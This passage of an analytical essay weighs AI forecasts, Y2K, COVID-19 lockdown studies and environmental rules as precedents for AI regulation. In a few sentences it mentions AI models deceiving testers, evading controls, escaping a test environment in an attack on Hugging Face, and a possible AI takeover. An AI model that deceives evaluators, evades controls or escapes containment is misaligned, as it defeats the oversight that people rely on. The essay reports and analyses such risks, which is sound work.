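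The last row of the table supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread through the economy much more slowly than it improves. People have underestimated how well models would do on tests, but they were roughly right about how little this would change the economy by now. Critics are right that warnings of sudden mass unemployment have not come true. But the claim that experts exaggerate AI's abilities, which fit 1970 well, poorly describes the past few years. Confident dismissals have also fared badly. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

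Like the SWE-bench forecast, another prediction assumed faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they raised to 75% after more data came in by July. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, but software repair and company valuations lagged.

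They also reported an error in their graph of the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced. The two graded their own forecasts, which is a reason for caution, but they published their individual predictions and the results in a spreadsheet.

Other forecasters overestimated AI performance on the same software test. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. The respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

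### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

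The change in November was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone was making research 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

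They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to reach this forecast. The simplest extends recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and predicts a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Another keeps only the simulated futures from their older model in which AI has already sped up research by 1.7 times. The median date in those futures is February 2027. When they also require that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moves later again, because slower growth so far suggests that future growth will be slower too.

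Most of these methods depend on figures from one company or on METR's estimate of that company's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is near the bottom of that range, much of the reason for the update disappears. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry, say that their modelling may contain errors, and have not worked out why their old model went wrong.

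Forecasters should change their minds when new evidence surprises them, so the shifting dates are not a good reason to ignore the group, though critics may see them as one. The evidence in this case came from outside the group, and the old forecasts remain online for anyone who wants to score them. The main prediction applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, which the group is urging companies to make. If that condition holds, everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether the prediction was right.

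### Why nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe

All these AI forecasts concern what models can do and what follows in business and research. Someone who predicts capabilities well might still be badly wrong about whether AI will kill people. The same tournament participants answered questions about benchmarks and about human extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. So the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks and the experts' somewhat better one are not good reasons to favor the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk over the superforecasters' low ones.

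A few forecasts of catastrophe do have dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months after November 2026. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, critics will probably add this to their lists of failed forecasts. How much it should count against him depends on the probability he had in mind, which is unclear from the word "potential".

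Years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 95% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so it favours the second view by a factor of only 1.05. Ten such years favour it by a factor of about 1.7. One year without a catastrophe would almost completely discredit someone who had predicted near-certain doom within that year, but few of the people warning about AI predict that.

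Researchers can score predictions about intermediate steps. Climate scientists can check whether warming so far matches the theory behind a forecast for 2100, though they cannot yet check the forecast itself. AI researchers could similarly predict how often models will deceive their testers, evade controls or help attackers, and record those predictions before anyone measures the rates. The attack on Hugging Face was one such intermediate step. It confirms the warning that models might escape from a test, but it does not show whether such escapes will get worse faster than companies learn to prevent them.

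### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Even a complete record of past warnings would be hard to interpret, because people sometimes prevent what they were warned about. This is called the preparedness paradox. The standard example is Y2K, and critics of AI regulation keep comparing it to AI risk. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) still made the comparison in November.

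Programs that stored years as two digits might read 2000 as 1900 and calculate that a loan was a century overdue or that a newborn baby was 100 years old. Companies and governments worldwide spent about $300 billion finding and repairing such code, according to a widely quoted estimate. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. January 1, 2000, passed with few serious failures.

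Programmers missed some errors, and these show that the fault could do harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. In the United States, the system that processed images from spy satellites broke down for several hours. Programmers had found and corrected a great many similar faults beforehand, and nobody disputes that those faults existed.

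Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for the Y2K bug late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin emphasised such comparisons in a 2005 article and concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

The comparison is imperfect because some of these countries relied less on computers, and all of them could use software that American companies had already corrected. But it still counts against the most dramatic forecasts. If the fault could have brought down whole economies, the least prepared countries should have suffered visibly. The evidence doesn't support calling Y2K a hoax or crediting programmers with saving civilisation. Most likely, the danger was real for banks, payrolls and hospitals, the predictions of collapse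 were wrong, and some of the money was wasted.

People could judge Y2K only because preparations for it varied. The same comparison could work for ordinary AI accidents. If companies with lax safeguards have no more accidents than companies with strict ones, the safeguards probably aren't helping much. The comparison would not work for a catastrophe that struck everyone at once, because the careful and the careless would suffer together. For that kind of danger, people will have to rely on a record of faults found and repaired, which the programmers of 1999 also had. A company that catches a model evading its controls before release has similar evidence, but outsiders can use it only if the company publishes what it found.

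## Studies of what pandemic restrictions achieved and cost

In 2020 governments restricted daily life at different times and to very different degrees, so researchers can compare places, as economists did after Y2K. These studies bear on critics' claims in the AI debate that precaution against COVID-19 did more harm than good and that emergency powers do not end. The best-known estimates of the lives saved in Europe's first wave differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because the researchers compared lockdowns with different alternatives.

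### Why the effect of a lockdown is hard to isolate

Frightened people stay at home whether or not the law requires it. Governments tend to issue orders when cases are rising, which is also when people become frightened, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect by including the effect of fear.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of people's own caution, using mobile-phone records of customer visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area and the same week that faced different rules. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in all, and they attributed only about 7 of those points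 to the orders. A naive comparison suggested that the orders had cut visits by about half.

Visits also dropped before most orders took effect, dropped further where more people had died, and shifted from busy shops to quiet ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

A comparison across a border misses any effect that an order has on both sides. An Iowan who hears that Illinois has shut down may start to take the virus more seriously. A British survey cited in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) offers some evidence for this. People who answered just after Boris Johnson announced the lockdown were more worried than those who answered just before. Laws may therefore have caused some of the caution that looks voluntary.

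Another bias makes lockdowns look worse than they were. If the governments with the worst outbreaks impose the strictest rules, strict rules will coincide with high death tolls even when the rules save lives.

### Three million lives or a few thousand

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) gives the high estimate, that restrictions in 11 countries averted about 3.1 million deaths. The researchers used recorded deaths to estimate the number of infections, and used that to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. It fell from about 3.8 to 0.66 by May 4, 2020. To calculate the deaths averted, they simulated an epidemic in which the reproduction number had stayed at its starting level.

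Flaxman and colleagues' model allowed the reproduction number to change only when a government introduced a measure, so it attributed the effects of voluntary changes in behaviour to government measures. They called the comparison with a no-measures scenario "illustrative only" for this reason, though they noted that it also left out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. A rough calculation shows how artificial the scenario is. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, and 3.1 million deaths is 0.8% of them. If about 1% of infections are fatal, some four-fifths of the population would have had to catch the virus by early May, without changing their behaviour as millions died.

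Sweden, one of the 11 countries, had no general lockdown, yet Flaxman and colleagues estimated that its reproduction number had also fallen below 1. Their estimate implies that a country could bring the first wave under control with milder rules, advice and voluntary caution.

In a commentary on Flaxman's paper, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) object that the reproduction number falls by itself as fewer people remain to be infected. This is true but matters little here. Flaxman estimated that at most 4% of the population had caught the virus, which would lower the reproduction number by about 4%, but it fell by 82%.

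The estimate was repeated without its caveats. Imperial College's press release, Wighton's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, quotes Flaxman as saying it was "clear to us" that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives. The Belgian state used the paper in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, according to *The coronavirus response*, a later article on pandemic modelling.

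Herby and two other economists produced the low estimate in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They screened 19,646 studies and used 22. Studies based on scores for the overall strictness of governments' rules implied that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%. Studies of particular measures implied a reduction of 10.7%. This range corresponds to about 6,000 to 23,000 lives saved in Europe and 4,000 to 16,000 in the United States.

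The 3.2% is the effect of the average lockdown relative to a policy of recommendations, not relative to doing nothing. Herby and colleagues accept that some restrictions may have been necessary to prompt people to be careful. The figure also depends on how they weighted the eight results behind it, which range from a 35% fall in deaths to a 12% rise. The unweighted average is 8.9%. Three of the eight results carry about three-quarters of the weight because their standard errors are small. A small standard error means little random noise, but the result may still be biased.

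Their estimates for the measures that at least three studies had examined were:

| Measure | Studies | Change in COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandates | 3 | −18.7% |
| Business closures | 5 | −7.5% |
| School closures | 4 | −5.9% |
| Travel restrictions | 5 | −3.4% |
| Stay-at-home orders | 12 | −2.0% |
| Limits on gatherings | 4 | +5.9% |

Bans may have produced the result in the last row by driving people from parks into living rooms, as Herby and colleagues suggest, or the result may be noise, since it comes from a handful of studies.

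Much of the criticism concerns which studies Herby and colleagues left out. Cochrane Austria, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, said the selection rules in the 2022 version focused on excluding studies. There was good reason to exclude Flaxman and colleagues, whose method could not detect voluntary caution. The exclusion of studies on the timing of lockdowns is harder to justify, because those studies hold much of the evidence if early lockdowns work better than late ones. Herby and colleagues also admit that they left this rule out of the protocol they published in advance. AJMC's *Controversial Paper Claims COVID-19 "Lockdowns" Had Little Public Health Effect* reported objections to the first version's definition of a lockdown as well. Herby and colleagues count any single compulsory measure as a lockdown, so a country with only a mask mandate would have had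 one.

They also play down the problem that governments imposed restrictions in response to outbreaks. Their first reason is that no European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one death per million when its rules became strict. But deaths occur about three weeks after infection, and if infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time. A country with hardly any deaths could therefore have had a large outbreak, and its government could have known this from its hospitals. Their second reason, that governments mostly copied their neighbours, is more persuasive.

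This estimate also spread without its caveats. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, found that Fox News and Daily Mail articles about the first version had drawn more than 130,000 reactions, comments and shares. That version put the reduction at 0.2%, and the published range is at least 16 times higher. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did lockdowns work?*, which promoted a book-length version, called lockdowns "a global policy failure of gigantic proportions".

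Flaxman and colleagues estimated the combined effect of everything governments and the public did, compared with doing nothing. Herby and colleagues estimated how much legal orders added to the effect of advice. So it is quite possible that staying apart saved an enormous number of lives in the spring of 2020 and that legal orders were responsible for a modest share of them.

### Sweden and the American states

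Excess mortality avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how many people a country tested or what doctors wrote on death certificates. In UnHerd in November 2025, the economist David Paton cited Sweden's excess mortality, one of the lowest in western Europe, as evidence that lockdowns were unnecessary.

He is right about the ranking over the whole pandemic. Most estimates for 2020 to 2022 put Sweden close to Norway and Denmark and well below Britain, though the order depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. In 2020 alone, however, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's. Sweden also imposed some restrictions, banning larger gatherings and visits to nursing homes and moving older pupils to online lessons. An official Swedish commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on advice had been broadly right, but that the government should have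 taken stronger measures in February and March 2020.

Luck also affected outcomes. Herby and colleagues note that the virus struck harder in regions with late winter school holidays, because skiers brought it home from the Alps. Stockholm was one of these regions, so first-wave comparisons of Sweden with its neighbours partly reflect the timing of school holidays.

Ruhm (2024), in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, compared all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from July 2020 to June 2022. He began in July because the first wave had hit a few places, mainly around New York, before policy could make much difference. About 1.18 million more Americans died in those two years than normal. Ruhm estimates that this excess would have been 10 to 21% lower if every state had adopted rules like those of the ten strictest, and 13 to 17% higher if every state had copied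 the ten most lenient.

The range comes from two ways of allowing for the fact that some states were less healthy to begin with. Subtracting each state's earlier death rate probably overstates the benefit of strict rules, while dividing by that rate probably understates the benefit. But with only 51 data points, Ruhm could not adjust for much else. People in strict states may have been more willing to get vaccinated regardless of the rules, and differences in behaviour, including vaccination, account for between half and four-fifths of the gap he found.

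Ruhm concludes that restrictions worked, contrary to what their opponents say. But the evidence was weakest for limits on activity, such as stay-at-home orders and closures, and stronger for mask and vaccine rules. Herby and colleagues reach nearly the opposite overall verdict, but they also found more benefit from mask mandates than from stay-at-home orders. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) found that states with more mandates had fewer infections, but that few individual mandates made a measurable difference. The critics' case against closures is therefore much stronger than their case against restrictions in general.

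### What the restrictions cost

School closures did the clearest harm. They also depended on official decisions more than any other restriction did, because a family can avoid restaurants without an order but cannot keep a school open. In a 2023 paper, Rebecca Jack, Emily Oster and two co-authors compared test results in 11 American states. The share of pupils who passed mathematics fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2021. The fall was about 13 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person than in otherwise similar districts that did not. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries in a paper published the same year. They found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and researchers there found no loss in young children's reading.

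Ruhm found no evidence that school closures reduced deaths and thinks some states may have pursued them too aggressively. Herby and colleagues estimate, from four studies, that closures reduced deaths by about 6%. Closing schools in March 2020 may still have been reasonable, because nobody knew then how readily children spread the virus. Keeping them closed into 2021 is much harder to defend, because by then many European schools had reopened and officials could see the results.

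The economic cost is harder to assign. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost of each year of life saved in Britain. It starts from the half a million deaths that Imperial College's Report 9 forecast if there were no restrictions and subtracts the recorded deaths, which gives about 300,000 lives saved. At ten years each, that is 3 million years of life. It puts the cost in extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, or about £330,000 for each year of life saved. Britain's health service normally declines to pay more than about £30,000 for a drug that adds a year of life.

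The result depends heavily on that last comparison. Ten years at £30,000 each comes to £300,000 per life, whereas Ruhm uses American estimates of $4.7 million to $11.6 million. Even the lowest of these would make 300,000 lives worth about $1.4 trillion, slightly more than the £1 trillion cost at the usual exchange rates. Many of those who died were old, which is a reason to value years of life instead of lives, but reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions from the same number of deaths.

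Critics of lockdowns also tend to argue that the orders saved few lives because people were already staying at home, which fits badly with their claim that the orders wrecked the economy. People who were already staying at home had already stopped shopping. In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, the orders account for only about an eighth of the drop in customers, so they should get only a similar share of the blame for the slump. Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any response.

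They also warn that the slump itself may kill people. They estimate that after the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between poorer areas of England and the richest tenth widened by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK population. A similar effect after the pandemic would exceed all the years of life the restrictions saved. But this is a projection, and it doesn't separate the effects of the crisis from those of the spending cuts that followed.

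### Disagreement among experts

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that public debate failed during the pandemic. They point out that official plans written before 2020 contained doubts that closures would work and warnings about the harm they could cause. Governments imposed closures anyway, and scientists who objected faced hostility instead of argument. In their best example, three professors published the Great Barrington Declaration in October 2020, proposing to protect the old while letting others live normally. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a "devastating published take down".

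That was poor conduct for the head of an agency that funds scientists. But the three were not silenced. They had met the US health secretary that same week, thousands of researchers argued with them publicly in a rival statement, and one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, now holds Collins's old job. The planning documents were also less clear than critics suggest. Herby and colleagues write that official plans and reviews warned against lockdowns, but add in a footnote that the World Health Organization had recommended, on very weak evidence, closing schools and workplaces in an extraordinarily severe influenza pandemic.

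On March 22, 2020, the British government's behavioural advisers wrote that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among complacent people. They noted that some of these people might feel safe because few people their age were dying. Wood and colleagues quote this advice as evidence that officials deliberately distorted the risk. The passage supports the critics' suspicion of frightening messages better than any failed forecast does, because the advisers knew that young people's sense of safety might have some basis.

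Macedo and Lee also report that American states with stricter rules had no fewer COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. Public-health researchers usually reply that such comparisons include the first wave, when the virus reached New York before anyone could prepare. Ruhm designed his study to avoid this problem. Public-health researchers also say that hindsight makes the choices of March 2020 look easier than they were. That is a fair point about the first weeks, but it does not excuse failing to weigh the harms of restrictions in later months.

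The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry agrees with the book about that failure. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) rejects the criticism that Britain's governments were wrong to lock down in March 2020, but finds that none of them had a plan for ending the lockdown or examined closely enough what closing schools would do to children.

### What a week's delay cost

The Inquiry's main criticism was that the governments acted "too little, too late". It found that if England had locked down on March 16, 2020, instead of March 23, about 23,000 fewer people would have died there by July 1, a reduction of 48%.

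The reasoning assumes exponential growth. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gave a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days for mid-March, which lowers the multiple to between 3.2 and 3.7.

The Inquiry's figure implies an even smaller multiple. If locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48%, the delay multiplied them by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. One likely reason the multiple is this low is that people had already begun to keep apart after the government issued advice on March 16. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary writes that the academic paper behind the estimate accounted for this voluntary caution but did not make that clear.

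Connah was replying to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which had questioned the executive summary's statement that modelling "has established" the number. He conceded that the word was "too definitive" but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quotes two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who had similarly objected that the Inquiry treated speculative modelling as fact.

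Paton goes further in UnHerd, arguing that if lockdowns reduce deaths by about 3%, one extra week cannot halve them. But the 3% is an average over early and late lockdowns, from a meta-analysis that left out studies of timing, so it can't rule that out. His better evidence is a study of many countries in *Health Economics*, which found no fewer excess deaths where governments acted earlier. He also cites Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown. If Wood is right, advice and fear were enough to bring infections down in the first wave. Acting sooner might still have saved thousands of lives, but it need not have meant a legal order. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry comes close to this view when it says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

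The lesson carries over to AI only if the harm spreads as an infection does, with each case causing more. A program that copies itself from computer to computer would fit, and a method of attack that criminals pass on to one another might. A single attack with a weapon that a model helped to design would not, although the weapon itself might be contagious. Someone would also have to notice the spread early and take a measure that stops it. Shutting down one company's model, for example, would not stop copies that are already elsewhere.

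The harm from delay also depends on the doubling time. If some harm from AI doubled every three months, a week's delay would increase it by only about 5%, but a year's delay would multiply it by 16. In the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, it would double six times, growing by a factor of 64. This is a reason to pass laws before a crisis and to give someone the power to act quickly during one.

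The calculation assumes that the danger is real, so it doesn't justify acting on every alarm. In 1976 American officials rushed out a vaccination programme against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and Herby and colleagues use it as a warning about hasty decisions. A government that always moves a week earlier will sometimes take precautions it didn't need, which is tolerable for masks but much less so for school closures.

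### When the restrictions ended

Bate's claim that emergency powers outlast the emergency resembles an older one by the economic historian Robert Higgs, whom Herby and colleagues cite. Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which government grows in each emergency and never shrinks all the way back.

The most drastic restrictions were temporary, though closures initially meant to last weeks continued in some form for about a year. According to Ruhm, American states had essentially phased out closures and stay-at-home orders by June 2021 and general mask requirements by March 2022. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the next month.

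In much of America, Republican governors and legislatures instead limited public health officials' powers, leaving them with less power in the next pandemic than they had in the last. By early 2022, 13 states had prohibited vaccine mandates and 7 had outlawed mask requirements in schools.

Less visible powers outlasted the closures. The US national emergency ended in April 2023 and the separate public health emergency in May, about two years after the closures. Until that May, officials used a public health rule known as Title 42 to expel migrants at the border more than two million times. In December 2024 the US government extended special legal protection for makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments to the end of 2029. British ministers also kept the main power they had used for lockdowns, because it came from a 1984 public health law.

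Bate's claim therefore fails for the powers people usually have in mind, such as stay-at-home orders, but holds up better for others. Stay-at-home orders disrupt every voter's life, so politicians have reason to end them. Few voters notice rules that affect migrants or drug companies. Power over a handful of AI developers would be more like these less noticed rules, although the developers have money and lawyers to oppose it.

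### Whether the disaster led to better preparation

The pandemic offers little encouragement to those who warn about AI and hope that a serious but survivable accident would persuade governments to act. Scientists learned a great deal about making vaccines and tracking viruses, but the American government gave up part of its capacity to use that knowledge. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, and the Trump administration left it without staff. In August 2025 the administration also cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology that had produced the fastest vaccines of the pandemic. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but without the United States, which had begun to leave the organization.

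In the LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) argued that the pandemic is the wrong precedent for AI. People regard a pandemic as a natural disaster that no government can fully prevent, but they think a nuclear meltdown should never happen and blame whoever allowed it. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the United States made new nuclear plants extremely hard to build. On this view, an AI disaster attributable to a particular company would produce the same reaction.

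Commenters on the post raised good objections. Bucky noted that limiting an industry is politically easier than spending public money on preparation, because voters don't see the growth they lose. That supports lc's prediction but suggests a different reason for it. Bucky also worried that a small accident, which is more likely than a large one, would not be enough. Donald Hobson doubted that people would agree on what caused an AI failure. Scientists still dispute whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory, and the failure's cause could be just as unclear if experts could blame hackers, operators or faulty equipment instead. Rob Bensinger thought a "warning shot" could speed up dangerous development as easily as slow it down.

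The nuclear example is also an imperfect comparison with AI. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident worsened the industry's existing decline, whereas AI companies are expanding fast.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of lc's prediction, because everyone knew whose models were responsible. Stronger bills followed within months, but no new law had been enacted by early December. The attack killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a fatal accident.

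## Studies of what environmental rules achieved and cost

Most pandemic restrictions lasted less than two years, but some environmental rules have been in force for decades, so researchers have had time to compare their results with what officials expected. Critics who compare AI regulation to climate policy usually assume that such rules cost a lot, achieve little, and make no sense unless rival countries, especially China, accept them too.

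### Predicted and measured costs

American agencies estimate the cost of a major rule before issuing it. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared such estimates with later measurements for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American. They generally called an estimate accurate if the measured cost came within 25% of it. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for two and got it about right for five. The researchers could not tell for the other six. They reached the same conclusion about total costs in the version they published in 2000.

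Some of the errors were very large. Officials once expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and destroyed only three.

Other forecasts of total cost were too high because companies reduced pollution less than expected. If officials expect companies to remove 100 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, and the companies remove only 60 tons at that price, the total cost is 40% below the forecast, but the public also gets 40% less of the benefit. Harrington and colleagues found several cases like this. After a 1976 safety standard for coke ovens, for instance, companies spent far less than expected, mainly because they did not fully comply. Federal estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high.

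Later reviews also do not clearly support either side. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could not determine whether the agency's cost forecasts were generally too high or too low. For ten of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the agency had not expected. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, counted ten overestimates of cost and two underestimates, but nine of the ten overestimates come from efficiency standards for household appliances and a loan programme for sewage plants in four states. One of the two underestimates concerned a biofuel mandate. The price of credits under the mandate, a rough ceiling on what it added to the price of fuel, exceeded the EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400%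 in 2013.

The official estimate, with a wide margin on both sides, is therefore a sensible starting point for judging what a new rule will cost. But these reviews mostly count what companies spend to comply, and James Pethokoukis and other critics of AI rules worry more about the products and discoveries that never appear. Harrington and colleagues left out such indirect costs because they could not get figures for individual rules. They cite models of the whole economy in which the long-run cost of regulation exceeds direct spending by 30 to 50%. A cheap audit would still be cheap if its cost rose by that much. But the models describe established industries, and the loss could be proportionally larger in a technology that changes every few months.

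### Acid rain

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which makes rain acidic and damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress passed a law to halve these emissions from their 1980 level, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The government gave power companies allowances that each permitted one ton of emissions, and let the companies trade them.

Trading emission allowances lowers the cost of a given cut in emissions. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $400. If allowances sell for $250, the first plant removes an extra ton and sells its spare allowance to the second. Each is $150 better off, and total emissions stay the same.

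EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) gives the early price forecasts and the prices that followed:

| Period | Forecast price per ton | Actual price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | $250–500 | Mostly $100–200, with a low of $65 in 1996 |
| 2000–2003 | $500–1,000 | Mostly below $200 |
| December 2005 | $500–1,000 | About $1,600, for a short time |

Defenders of regulation tend to leave out the last row. The Cato Institute makes this complaint about Gina McCarthy, a later head of the EPA. The EPA attributes the price spike mainly to a new rule that would cut power stations' sulphur emissions by a further 70%. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita added to it by threatening supplies of natural gas, the main alternative to coal. The price soon dropped below $1,000.

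The programme was cheap, but mostly about as cheap as the EPA had forecast. Supporters have claimed that it cost a tenth of what people had predicted, but *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman, 1998) shows that this claim compares unlike things: early figures of $1,000 to $2,000 a ton and an allowance price of about $100 during a glut of allowances. In a glut, the price does not reflect what companies have already spent on equipment. The average cost of removing a ton was about $200, and the original forecasts for the full programme were $225 to $500. Total spending in the first two years was $700 million to $900 million a year, at the low end of the EPA's forecast, according to the studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed.

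The US system for trading sulphur dioxide allowances also worked. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that power stations' sulphur emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25%. They put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from people living longer because they breathed in fewer fine particles, an effect Congress had hardly considered. The lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected.

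Opponents of regulation can claim part of this success, because about a third of the early cuts came from the earlier deregulation of the railways, which more than halved the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. The other two-thirds came from the programme, which was flexible enough to let companies switch to low-sulphur coal instead of installing expensive equipment.

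AI regulators could copy that flexibility by requiring a result, such as keeping a model inside its test environment, and letting the company choose the method. They could not copy the market, because nobody knows how to measure a unit of AI risk, whereas tons of sulphur dioxide are largely interchangeable and can be measured by a sensor in a chimney.

### What carbon prices have done to emissions

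A carbon price makes emitters pay for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, through either a tax or tradable allowances. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 80 studies of 21 such schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the scheme. Seventeen of the schemes had statistically significant reductions, ranging from about 5% to 21%.

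Part of the average reflects publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer studies that find an effect. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the results with enough statistical power to detect an effect reliably, the average fell to 6.8%. Almost half the studies had design weaknesses, such as a poor choice of comparison group, but leaving those studies out barely changed the average.

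The European Union's carbon-pricing scheme, one of the best studied, cut emissions by an estimated 7.3%. It covers 38% of the EU's emissions, so if the reduction applies only to those, it comes to less than 3% of the total. That is a small reduction, but the price was also low, averaging $20 a ton over the periods studied. Very few researchers have examined what happens when a government raises an existing carbon price, so the effect of a much higher price is uncertain. Carbon pricing has reduced emissions, but no price studied came close, by itself, to achieving the 45% cut that the IPCC's 1.5°C target required by 2030.

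### Bad bargains, nuclear power and cheap gas

Critics of the cost of climate policy have better examples than carbon prices. In 2009 the federal government paid Americans to trade in old cars for more efficient ones. *'Cash for Clunkers' program is expensive way to cut carbon emissions* (2009) reports the economist Christopher Knittel's calculation that this cost at least $237 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, when the projected price of an American carbon credit was about $28. The programme was very poor value as climate policy, though the money was also meant to revive car sales during a recession.

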